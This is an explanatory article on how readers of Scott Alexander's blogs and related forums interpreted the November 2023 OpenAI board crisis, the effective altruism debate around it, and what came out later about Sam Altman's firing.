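# How readers of Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten interpreted the 2023 OpenAI board crisis

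## The five days at OpenAI and the readers who discussed them

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired chief executive Sam Altman. Five days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were off the board. The board ran a charity that legally controlled the business, and it gave the public almost no explanation for the firing. So people argued about what Altman had done and whether a charity's board could in practice govern a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

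Some of that argument took place on websites connected to Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and essayist. Many of his readers had spent years discussing whether advanced AI might kill everyone. Many also belonged to, or gave money through, effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that many commentators blamed for the firing.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* recounts that OpenAI added a "capped-profit" subsidiary in 2019, and that Microsoft pledged $1 billion at about the same time. Investors in the subsidiary could earn a return up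 to a fixed limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft later committed about $10 billion more in cash and computing credits. It held a minority stake and had no seat on the board.

The charity's board could hire and fire the chief executive, and it owed its duty to the mission ahead of any shareholder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI for much the same audience as Alexander, described this arrangement on November 20 in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023). He noted that investors had been warned that the company had no obligation ever to turn a profit. He also found it odd how OpenAI described the board's independence. A charity of this type usually needs a majority of directors whom it does not employ, but OpenAI instead claimed that most of its directors had no financial stake in the company, which was possible because Altman owned no shares.

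At the start of November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, strategy director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Three other directors had left earlier in the year, and their seats were still empty.

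Those empty seats made the firing possible. Under OpenAI's bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, with no warning and no formal meeting. The board had six members, so Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were just enough for a majority.

### November 17 to November 22

The four told Altman he was fired on a video call on Friday, November 17, without Brockman. According to Mowshowitz, the only other person they had told in advance was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who learned on Thursday night that she would become interim chief executive. Microsoft got one minute's warning. The board wrote in its public announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. It gave no examples that day or in the days that followed.

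Brockman lost the chair in the same announcement but kept a job at the company, reporting to the new chief executive. This puzzled people. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) left open whether Brockman was somehow implicated or had simply disagreed with the other four board members. He resigned within hours. Three researchers followed, including Jakub Pachocki, who had led the work on GPT-4, then the company's best model.

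Sutskever defended the decision to the staff. When someone used the word "coup," he said he understood the word choice but disagreed, because the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern the most important company in the world, he conceded that there was "a not ideal element to it."

By Saturday, investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital were working to get Altman back. Thrive was a venture firm about to lead a share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors faced deadlines to resign on Saturday afternoon and again on Sunday. Reporters wrote that they had agreed in principle to resign, but that the talks had stalled over who would replace them and whether they would have to issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. Mowshowitz thought such a statement could be legally dangerous for them, given what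 they had already published.

On Sunday, November 19, Altman entered OpenAI's offices on a visitor's pass and posted a photograph of it. Murati, whom the board had appointed to run the company two days earlier, was by then trying to rehire him. The board bypassed her and hired Emmett Shear, who became the third person to run OpenAI in three days. Shear was the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch and had spoken in favor of slowing AI development.

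Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded a few hours later, just before 3 a.m. on Monday in New York, by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. This gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go together. At 8:15 Sutskever wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He then signed a letter demanding that the board, himself included, resign.

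The staff letter did more than anything else to settle the matter. Its signatories wrote that the directors' conduct had shown they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI," and complained that the board had never backed its allegations with written evidence, despite many requests. They said they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They also asked for two new lead independent directors, and suggested Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had sat on the board until that year. They alleged that the directors had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission."

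The reported number of employees who had signed the letter rose through the day. Mowshowitz recorded 505 out of 770 and then a claim of about 650. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that more than 95 percent had signed by mid-afternoon on Monday. The final figure usually given is 745 of 770, or about 97 percent. Murati's name came first and Sutskever's twelfth.

It is harder to tell from those signatures what the staff believed. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign," which is weaker than a promise, and they had a pending share sale and a standing job offer to consider. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The threat worked regardless, because the directors could not run the company without the people who built its AI.

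Late on November 21 the two sides reached a deal, and by November 22 Altman was chief executive again. Taylor became chair of a new interim board. Its other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep a seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. Two weeks later, in *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), Alexander described the three interim directors as mutually agreeable figures whose job was to form a full board.

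The capped-profit arrangement lasted for about two years after the crisis. In October 2025, Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had completed a recapitalization. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and holds equity in it that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion.

### Alexander's blogs and the forums around them

Alexander wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex* (SSC) from 2013 to 2020 and has written its successor, *Astral Codex Ten* (ACX), since January 2021. His essays cover psychiatry, statistics, politics, philosophy and AI. Readers often argue at length in the comments, and a weekly open thread lets them discuss any topic. His main discussion of the OpenAI crisis appeared in *Mantic Monday*, his recurring column about forecasting and prediction markets, where people bet on how a question will turn out and the prices serve as probability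 estimates.

The subreddit r/slatestarcodex kept the old blog's name. Alexander's standing notice, which appears in *Open Thread 302* and others, lists it as "unofficial," alongside a chat server, a bulletin board and in-person meetups. Volunteers moderate the subreddit and do not allow "culture war" topics, meaning political and social disputes in which people tend to side with their own group.

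The subreddit used to have a weekly thread for those disputes. It closed in 2019, at Alexander's request, after people who objected to it had harassed him. The regulars moved to a new subreddit, The Motte, and in 2022 they left Reddit for an independent site. They still run a weekly thread, and a member posted OpenAI's announcement in the *Culture War Roundup for the week of November 13, 2023* (2023). A moderator scolded the poster for supplying a link with too little commentary, and added that the culture-war implications were unclear and that people were mostly speculating. Other members objected that the link had started a big discussion, and one of them found the OpenAI story more interesting than the war in Gaza or the election of Javier Milei in Argentina. The Motte grew out of Alexander's readership, and some members still read him, but it has had its own site and rules for years,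 so their comments are evidence about The Motte rather than about his readers as a whole.

Two related sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, also come up often in this story. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI risk that grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The EA Forum is where effective altruists discuss their movement. Many people read all of these sites, and a comment on one can spread quickly to the others.

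### Effective altruism and the safety of AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then fund or work on them. It first became known for comparing charities by their results, such as the number of lives saved per thousand dollars spent on malaria bed nets. Some effective altruists then applied the same reasoning to possible future disasters. They argued that if there is even a modest chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, work that lowers the chance could matter more than almost any other charity. EA donors became major funders of the AI safety movement, a loose group of researchers, funders and advocates who try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Many people in that movement are not effective altruists, and many effective altruists work only on other causes, such as poverty or animal welfare.

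Alexander's readers overlapped with both because all three groups developed in the same part of the internet. Alexander wrote on LessWrong before starting SSC, has urged readers for years to give to effective charities, and takes the danger from AI seriously. In *Mantic Monday* he calls people who share that last concern "safetyists." Not all of his readers share it. In the ACX comments after the crisis, several people wrote that they admired the work on malaria nets but had no patience for what they called AI doomerism, and one asked whether the movement should split in two.

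Readers also had a recent scandal to compare the crisis with. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud on November 2, 2023, fifteen days before the OpenAI board acted. The technology critic Molly White observed in *Effective obfuscation* (2023) that people outside Silicon Valley had first heard of effective altruism through Bankman-Fried's rise and fall.

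### Which readers left a record

The evidence for what these readers thought is lopsided. It includes no r/slatestarcodex threads about the firing, because Reddit bars automated research tools from its pages. That is a serious gap, since the subreddit is where one would expect to find hour-by-hour reactions from November 17 to 22. The remaining evidence is Alexander's ACX posts and the comments under them, chiefly those under his defense of effective altruism, published at the end of November, and his forecasting column of December 4. Both posts appeared after Altman's return, so the commenters already knew who had won, which may have made them readier to call the board's plan foolish.

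The commenters also may not be representative of the readers. In the December column, Alexander joked about showing someone's dating profile to 50,000 people, which gives a rough idea of the audience. Only a small part of an audience that size comments, and a few energetic people can fill a page by replying to each other. The topic of a post also affects who comments. An essay defending effective altruism attracts critics and defenders, while readers with no strong view mostly leave without commenting. A long stretch of the discussion under the December column didn't mention OpenAI and was about whether Taylor Swift deserved to be *Time*'s Person of the Year.

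## The explanations readers weighed for the firing

The board wouldn't say what Altman had not been candid about, so everyone else had to guess from leaks and the wording of the announcement. Some people bet on their guesses, and CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) reported that such bets on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency betting site, totaled more than $250,000 after the first weekend.

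Most of the readers' serious guesses were versions of four explanations. The directors may have thought Altman was developing AI too fast. OpenAI may have made a secret breakthrough that frightened the directors. Altman may have lied to them, as they had more or less said. Or he may have been trying to push Toner off the board, and they fired him first. Several of these could be true together, which made them hard to bet on.

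### The first weekend at The Motte

On November 17, members of The Motte knew little beyond what was in the announcement. In the *Culture War Roundup for the week of November 13, 2023*, one member found it unusually harsh. Companies usually say that a failed chief executive is leaving for new projects or to spend time with family, the member wrote, but this statement read as if Altman should be happy that OpenAI wasn't suing him. Others looked for something bad enough to explain the tone. One guessed fraud or stolen intellectual property, but another replied that other executives would surely have gone too. Someone else thought Altman might have broken nonprofit law by accident, for instance by lending the charity's employees to the company's engineers. Members also brought up old personal allegations against Altman, but several doubted that these would suddenly cost him his job.

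It wasn't clear which side had won. One member asked whether investors had removed an obstacle to making money or whether committed directors had stopped Altman from destroying the world. By Saturday, another thought it looked like a coup by the people who cared about the nonprofit against the people who wanted to build a valuable company. Someone replied that if so, the board was doing its job, even if OpenAI didn't survive. The coup theory was a decent guess about the factions, but it didn't explain why the board had accused Altman of dishonesty, which directors who merely wanted a slower company had no need to do.

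### Too fast, or a secret breakthrough

If the board fired Altman for moving too fast, it should have had some product or decision in mind and wanted a more cautious successor. Some evidence supported this explanation. Shear, whom the board hired on Sunday, had called for slower development. Platformer reported that when Sutskever defended the firing to the staff by appealing to the mission, some employees took it as a hint that speed was the issue. In *The Atlantic*, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described a deep disagreement inside OpenAI over whether to prioritize getting products to market or doing cautious research. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), who linked to their article on November 20, thought it strongly supported this explanation.

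People running the company denied that a safety dispute had caused the firing. Platformer also quoted Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices." He blamed a breakdown in communication. Lightcap wasn't a director, though, and he had staff and customers to calm. Shear wrote on November 20 that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. His denial is harder to dismiss because the board had just hired him and he was himself worried about AI, so he had little reason to hide a safety dispute.

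In The Motte's next weekly thread, *Culture War Roundup for the week of November 20, 2023* (2023), one commenter sided firmly with Toner. The commenter suspected that AI might be the reason we have never met aliens, and thought a delay of a hundred or even a thousand years would be worth it to avoid extinction. This argument supports Toner's desire for caution, but it isn't evidence that caution motivated her vote.

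The main support for the breakthrough theory came on November 22, the day Altman returned, when Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. One source connected it with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could reliably solve grade-school math problems. If this was the cause, we would expect the directors to have acted in alarm soon after reading the letter and to have mentioned it once they were free to talk. Reuters hadn't seen the letter, and its sources described it as one grievance on a longer list. The Motte member who posted the story pointed out that GPT-4 could already do some fairly complex math and suspected that the reporters might have misunderstood, but still felt that AGI was getting closer.

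Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, also bet on Q*. Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* that they seemed to think Q* existed, was not a breakthrough, and had played no part in the firing. They were probably right about the firing, since the people who removed Altman have since complained at length about his conduct but not about Q*. They did worse on the technology. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. The model that came out of it that September, o1, worked through problems step by step before answering and was much better at math than GPT-4.

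### Toner's paper and the vote count

On November 21 *The New York Times* reported a fight, known to few outsiders until then, over a paper Toner had co-written for her center at Georgetown. The paper was about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. A member of The Motte found and posted the relevant pages, which described how the release of ChatGPT had led rivals to speed up or get around their internal safety reviews. The pages contrasted this with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, which had held back its chatbot Claude until a similar product was already out. The paper called this delay a "costly signal" because Anthropic had given up possible revenue, which gave outsiders some reason to believe it was serious about restraint.

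Altman wrote to colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner for the paper. He thought it was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether Toner should be removed.

Commenters at The Motte disagreed about whether Altman's anger over the paper was reasonable. One thought it obviously was, because a director had praised a competitor for not releasing a product and criticized her own company for releasing a hugely popular one, and any chief executive should want her out. Another replied that this would be true at an ordinary corporation, but OpenAI's directors were there to slow the company down if the mission required it. This commenter was still glad that Altman had won. Almost nobody had read the paper, even in AI safety, which suggested that it had done little damage and that Altman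 was perhaps using it as a pretext.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Willison reposted on November 22, wrote that the pretext would have let Altman expel Toner and gain a temporary majority. He could have used that majority to appoint a friendly replacement, and then more of them, until he controlled the only body that oversaw him. Gwern thought that both sides understood this and had therefore failed all year to agree on new directors.

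The vote count fits this explanation if one counts Sutskever as Altman's ally before the split. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three of the six seats, so they needed one more vote to expel Toner. Once she was gone, they would have held three of the five remaining seats and could have filled the empty ones on their own, so the four who fired Altman might not have had the votes to do it a month later.

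A commenter on LessWrong, under *OpenAI facts from a weekend*, tried to explain Sutskever's change of side in the same way. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Sutskever was in a chat channel where executives discussed Toner. The commenter inferred that about two days before the firing, he saw them say that the real problem was effective altruism and that OpenAI needed to shed its links to it. In the commenter's account, this made Sutskever realize that Altman had misled him about why Toner had to go. That would make his decision very sudden, but later reporting put the start of his complaints well before then.

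### What had Altman lied about?

The Motte member who posted the *Times* story thought it made the board look disingenuous, because Altman seemed to have been perfectly candid about wanting Toner gone and the directors "just didn't like what he was about." A more sympathetic member wrote that everybody understands the problem of a leader who "tries to dismantle the structures that hold him accountable," and that many people would have supported the board if it had opened with that. Instead, the board had called Altman a liar and then refused to back up the charge, even to the chief executives it appointed afterward, so this member concluded that something else had to be going on.

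A press report then made things worse for the directors. It said they had told executives that they acted because of a slow loss of trust, not any single incident, and that Altman was so deft they couldn't give a specific example. One commenter called this the kind of excuse a four-year-old would give. The same commenter suspected a commercial grudge, because OpenAI had just announced a store for customized chatbots that competed with Poe, the chatbot service run by D'Angelo's company Quora.

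Another reader defended the directors by adapting an argument from an essay Alexander had written the previous December about how seldom the media tells outright lies. The reader argued that a skilled deceiver says few plainly false things and instead chooses which facts to stress and which to omit, leaving little for anyone to point to. A good reply was that even if the deception was subtle, the board could have described the real situation and what Altman had led them to believe, and that if the deception was too subtle to have had any effect, it wasn't a reason to fire him.

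The defender and the critic were both partly right. The defender described a real kind of dishonesty, and later testimony fits that description fairly well. But the critic identified what the board owed OpenAI's employees, who were about to decide whether to walk out. If the charge was true, there should have been records and witnesses, and the public had seen neither in November 2023.

### Alexander on betting about motives

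Two weeks after the crisis, Alexander discussed a Manifold market on why the board had fired Altman. The market was enormous for the site, with about 1.7 million units of play money in it. People had been sharing its price graph as a joke about how crazy the situation was. Alexander thought the graph mainly showed that "it's hard to design prediction markets for 'why' questions."

The market's creator had let anyone add an answer. Traders didn't always check whether their answer was already there, and some added ones that differed only slightly, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative." When two answers mean nearly the same thing, traders who agree about what happened may split their bets between them, so neither price shows how confident they are. At one point after the *Times* report, an answer about Altman undermining the independent directors by reprimanding Toner stood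 at 23 percent, which is hard to interpret because rival answers covered much of the same ground.

The market's creator had promised to pay out on every true answer, which encouraged people to write vague ones. Someone entered the board's own phrase, "Altman was not consistently candid in his communications." This answer was disqualified because it was almost certain to come true and would have been uninformative.

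The answers later settled down, though Alexander didn't know whether someone had tidied them or traders had converged. He thought the top five, leaving aside "we won't know," were all basically the same explanation: the board believed that Altman was manipulating it to get rid of Toner. Traders had therefore reached a firm conclusion, but the graph didn't show it.

Alexander preferred a second market, whose answers were mutually exclusive and whose payouts had to add up to 100 percent. As he understood it, if the creator decided that the firing was 90 percent about removing a board member and 10 percent about AGI, those answers would pay 90 and 10 percent. Someone who had bought the first answer at 70 would gain 20 on each share. This lets a market handle an event with several causes, although someone still has to decide how much each cause contributed. Traders in this market heavily favored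 the attempt to oust a board member and gave little weight to OpenAI having discovered AGI.

Alexander also noticed that a fixed list fails if the true story is one nobody thought of at the start, because it ends up under "Other" and the market becomes worthless. One alternative is to bet on a complete story. In Manifold's *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI*, traders bet on whether a long Reddit comment was broadly accurate in claiming that the directors had made a sensible tactical move and got what they wanted. The market was tiny, and a saved copy shows it at 26 percent. Since the story makes several claims, a low price doesn't show which of them traders doubted.

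By early December, Manifold traders and users of The Motte had reached roughly the same explanation, which centered on Toner's board seat. Alexander went a little further, suspecting the directors believed that Altman would otherwise have taken over the board and got rid of the nonprofit element. He admitted he didn't understand their poor public relations and was still curious about the full story.

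### What came out from 2024 onward

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which a commenter on the EA Forum quoted under *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but had rushed, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. According to OpenAI's summary, his conduct did not require his removal, and the board fired him because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development.

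This is direct evidence against the explanation that the firing was a dispute about speed, but OpenAI released only its own summary of the investigation. Zvi Mowshowitz later called the investigation "mostly fake" in *OpenAI #16*, while discussing reporting that it had looked only for narrow wrongdoing, such as possible crimes, in order to clear Altman and get things back to normal. Such a review could establish that the directors no longer trusted Altman without settling whether their distrust was justified.

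Two months later, safety researchers left the company. In his links post for May 2024, excerpted on the archive page *Altman*, Alexander wrote that OpenAI's safety team had "quit en masse in protest," and quoted one member on trust in Altman "collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one." Altman had apparently promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing power and then provided far less. Sutskever, who had led the team with Jan Leike, left too, after six months of near silence. Leike went to Anthropic.

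Alexander also reported on OpenAI's exit agreements. Kelsey Piper of *Vox* had found that the company was threatening to take back equity that former employees had already earned if they criticized it. Altman said he had not known about this, but a few days later Piper reported that his signature was on the documents. Alexander added that he was grateful to both Piper and Altman because they had defended him in the *New York Times* article that revealed his full name.

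The resignations came six months after the firing, so they couldn't have caused it. They do make the complaint about Altman more believable, because different people had a similar grievance. They also show why some readers found it hard to give up the safety explanation. A broken promise to a safety team is evidence about both honesty and priorities, and OpenAI had announced the computing promise in July 2023, four months before the crisis.

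Toner gave her first long account that same month, which Fortune (2024) described as an accusation of repeated dishonesty. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied outright. She said the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest. These were the kind of examples that The Motte's critics had demanded. But Toner was defending her own decision, and some LessWrong readers disputed whether Altman had publicly claimed to have no financial interest.

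For a while Alexander kept the power struggle as his main explanation. In a later essay excerpted on the same archive page, he wrote that Altman's attempt to fire independent directors had caused the coup. By Astral Codex Ten's *Links For April 2025* (2025) he had changed the emphasis. The *Wall Street Journal* had published an extract from a forthcoming book on Altman by Keach Hagey, one of its reporters, and Alexander announced that the real reason for the firing had finally come out: "he wasn't consistently candid." He added, "Not sure what I expected." That answer had been excluded from the Manifold market in 2023 because it was too vague to bet on.

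Hagey's account also gave Murati a larger role. Alexander concluded that the directors had relied heavily on her while she played the two sides off against each other. He still couldn't tell why the directors had explained themselves so badly.

Sutskever's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI became public in late 2025. Mowshowitz wrote that November about the testimony, which included a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." The memo was consistent with a December 2023 report that Sutskever had gone to fellow directors in early October with about twenty examples of Altman misleading people. Sutskever's lawyer had denied in March 2024 that his client approached the board. If the October date is right, Sutskever's campaign probably began before the argument over Toner's paper, though the fight over her board seat could still explain why the board acted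 when it did.

Alexander revised the story again in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For December 2025* (2025). He wrote that Murati and Sutskever may have led the effort and won over the other directors. They had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Sutskever blamed an inexperienced board for rushing. When the firing proved unpopular, Murati switched sides and left the directors to take most of the blame. In this version, the complaint came from two of the company's most senior managers, whereas in 2023 most outsiders had pictured a few people with safety ties acting against management.

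The December post also returned to a rumor from the week of the crisis that the board had tried to merge OpenAI with a rival lab. Alexander had noted in 2023 that traders doubted it. It now appeared that there had been a brief discussion of a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever suggested that the idea was Toner's, and Toner denied it. Alexander reported both claims without choosing between them, and he warned at the top of the post that he had not independently verified each link.

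### When a candor complaint is a safety complaint

OpenAI's outside directors couldn't inspect a model themselves, so they depended on Altman to tell them what the company had built and whether it had gone through the agreed checks. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had on several occasions given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Hagey described one such case, in which Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4. When Toner asked for the paperwork, it turned out that the panel had approved only one. The complaint about honesty was also a complaint about safety, because the directors needed accurate reports to oversee safety.

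Other complaints were not about safety in this way. Altman's ownership of the startup fund was a financial matter, as was much of the worry about his outside ventures. By several press accounts, he also told a fellow director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, when McCauley had said no such thing. That was a lie about board politics, and the candor and board-seat explanations overlap here because he needed one more vote to expel Toner.

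If Altman had moved just as fast but told the board everything, directors who objected to speed would still have fired him, while those who objected to deception would probably have kept him and argued with him. Most of what has come out since 2024 suggests that the directors objected to deception, because nearly all the specific complaints are about what Altman told people. But the same directors might not have gone so far if OpenAI had made something harmless. Their willingness to risk an $86 billion company over a loss of trust is easier to understand if they thought its product might one day be extremely dangerous.

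## Whether effective altruism was to blame, and what the crisis cost AI safety

People who blamed effective altruism for the firing often claimed together that some of the directors had ties to the movement, that they fired Altman because of those ties, and that the movement was responsible for the mess that followed. The ties are easy to document, but it is much less clear whether they caused the firing, or how responsible a whole movement is for a vote by four people.

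### Two directors or three

During the crisis, the news site Semafor wrote that three of OpenAI's six directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) had "deep ties" to effective altruism, and that Sutskever was sympathetic to it. A writer for the newsletter Obsolete checked this in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* (2023) and could confirm only two.

Nobody seriously disputed that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Platformer reported that both had worked in the movement. In the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023), a commenter noted that McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed some of the movement's main organizations. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement and the biggest funder of AI safety work, had gained a seat on OpenAI's board by supporting it when it was still only a nonprofit,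 and Alexander wrote that this seat later went to Toner. OpenAI had nevertheless claimed before the firing that none of its directors were effective altruists, which the Obsolete writer called "bullshit."

The evidence that D'Angelo was an effective altruist was weaker. He had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, and he sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana. Semafor also wrote that he had echoed the movement's concerns about AI, but didn't link to any examples. None of the long-time effective altruists the Obsolete writer asked thought he was one. His name had never come up on the EA Forum, where Toner's had appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24.

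D'Angelo had signed a public statement earlier in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. The LessWrong commenters noticed that Sutskever, Murati and Altman had signed it too, so it doesn't distinguish the directors who fired Altman from Altman himself. One of these commenters had read D'Angelo's tweets and got the impression that he wasn't very worried about AI.

Alexander wasn't sure how to count D'Angelo, who had never identified with effective altruism but seemed to have sided with it in the fight. But counting people by the side they took is circular, because anyone who voted to fire Altman would then count as an effective altruist.

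The label caused a small argument on the EA Forum as well. *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO "in principle"* (Fermi–Dirac Distribution, 2023) originally had "EAs are out" in its title. One member found this tribal, and another replied that it was literally accurate. The poster changed the title after learning that Larry Summers, who was joining the new board, had once said he liked effective altruism.

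### Whether the ties caused the firing

It took four votes to remove Altman, and only two of them, Toner's and McCauley's, clearly came from people in the effective altruism movement. The Obsolete writer pointed out that the other two came from people who had co-founded multibillion-dollar companies and held senior jobs at them, and doubted that Toner and McCauley had somehow made them incompetent. According to later accounts, many of the complaints about Altman's honesty came from Sutskever and Murati, neither of whom came from the movement.

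Toner's and McCauley's votes were still necessary. With two other people in those seats, the board might well not have fired Altman. But even if concern about AI made the difference, being concerned about AI isn't the same as belonging to effective altruism. The Obsolete writer objected that Semafor treated the two as interchangeable, and asked whether Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking, who also worried about intelligent machines, should count as sympathizers too.

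Effective altruism may have mattered more to Altman's side. A commenter in Fermi–Dirac Distribution's thread relayed a report that the executives who wanted OpenAI to cut its links to the movement were partly afraid that the press would describe them as "a bunch of effective altruists." The association had become embarrassing after FTX collapsed. If that fear was one reason for trying to remove Toner, and the directors acted to stop her removal, then the movement's bad reputation helped cause the crisis even if nobody in the movement had planned anything.

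EA Forum members also disagreed about their responsibility as a group. One argued that because Toner and McCauley sat on the boards of important effective altruist organizations, their performance at OpenAI was relevant to whether they should govern those organizations. This is a narrow and reasonable kind of responsibility. Another member wrote that "we at least were the good guys." Someone replied that the community had no agreed view of the firing and that nobody knew whether the directors' actions reflected its views. That person eventually suggested, as a compromise, that the directors might have been good guys as concerned humans and bad guys as board members.

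### Alexander's defense

Alexander discussed effective altruism's responsibility for the crisis in a post at the end of November, *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023). He didn't deny that effective altruists had been involved in the firing. He joked that socialists, Silicon Valley, the left and the right all hated the movement for opposite reasons and agreed only that it had done two things, "endorse SBF" (Sam Bankman-Fried) and "bungle the recent OpenAI corporate coup."

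He started from the premise that we should judge a movement by all its effects, including those that don't make the news. He thought most people care very little about deaths in poor countries and a lot about who runs a famous company, so they notice effective altruists only when something goes wrong and come to think of them as constantly screwing up.

He then listed the effects and repeatedly cited one of them, about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria. Most of this figure came from the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets and estimated that it had prevented 185,000 deaths. Alexander credited effective altruism with preventing them because GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, supplied about $90 million of the foundation's roughly $100 million a year. He added several years of donations to Malaria Consortium, which can prevent a death for $5,000 by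 GiveWell's estimate. At that rate, $100 million a year would save 20,000 lives annually, so he seems to have rounded his total down, if anything.

Alexander put the lives saved by effective altruist charities at about 50,000 a year and compared this with deaths Americans hear about. Each year about 20,000 people in the United States die from gun violence, 13,000 from AIDS and 8,000 from melanoma. The 3,000 killed on September 11, 2001, bring the total to 44,000, so in his telling the movement had done as much good as preventing all these deaths. The attacks happened only once, but the total without them is still 41,000.

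He thought the scandals were small compared with this. He summed up effective altruists' role in the OpenAI affair as being part of a board that fired a chief executive and "then backpedaled after he threatened to destroy the company." He thought that any group that does a lot will have some failures, and that effective altruism's record compared well with those of political parties, religions and big companies.

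This argument defends the malaria charities well if one accepts its premises, but it is less convincing on AI, where Alexander also claimed success. His list of accomplishments included getting two seats on OpenAI's board and having "held majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend." He was partly joking, but later in the essay he counted the same weekend among the movement's screwups. The claim of majority control is also doubtful, because four directors remained after the firing, so two seats were only half the board.

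Another entry credited the movement with helping to win a promise of computing power for OpenAI's safety team, a promise the company apparently later broke.

### The objections

The most damaging criticism came from Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI risk, in a comment on the EA Forum, where Pablo (2023) had shared *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*. Lifland agreed that effective altruists had done some very good things but didn't think the essay showed that the movement had been good for the world overall. Many of its most committed members ranked AI above every other cause. In a 2019 survey, its leaders wanted 54 percent of resources to go to long-term causes and 24 percent to short-term ones, giving AI the largest single share.

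Lifland calculated that, with about eight billion people alive, saving 200,000 of them is equivalent to lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000, even if one gives no weight to future generations. He thought the firing had arguably changed the risk by more than that, though he couldn't say in which direction. If so, the board's effect on AI risk could outweigh that of all the bed nets, and one can't call the boardroom failure small without knowing whether it made AI safer or more dangerous.

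Ben West, another Forum member, replied that Alexander was arguing from his critics' assumptions, and that people who dislike effective altruism would have stopped reading at the first mention of tiny changes in extinction risk. Lifland mostly accepted this, but complained that the title implied the movement was good on its own terms. Lifland also complained that people who prioritized the far future were sharing the essay without any such caveat.

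West was probably right about the intended audience. But Alexander had also written that he was proud of all of it, including the AI work, and that he saw a serious risk of human extinction from AI within decades. Once he claimed the AI work as a success, he needed some answer to Lifland's question about its overall effect.

Another EA Forum member, titotal, noted that the essay left out the movement's part in helping to start OpenAI, which many people in AI consider a big mistake. titotal also asked what would have happened without effective altruism, suggesting that many of the same people might have given to charity anyway and that a movement devoted only to well-tested health programs might have saved more lives. A commenter defending the movement under Alexander's essay gave a partial answer, saying that before GiveWell the main charity evaluator ranked charities by measures such as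 overhead costs, so donors had no easy way to find the ones that saved the most lives.

Forum members scored Alexander's list to see how much of it was about gaining power. One found that only 3 of 26 entries were. Another counted 8 of the 11 entries on AI, including the government task forces and the commitments from AI companies. The second scorer thought that someone who feared the movement would see many of those entries as reasons for concern.

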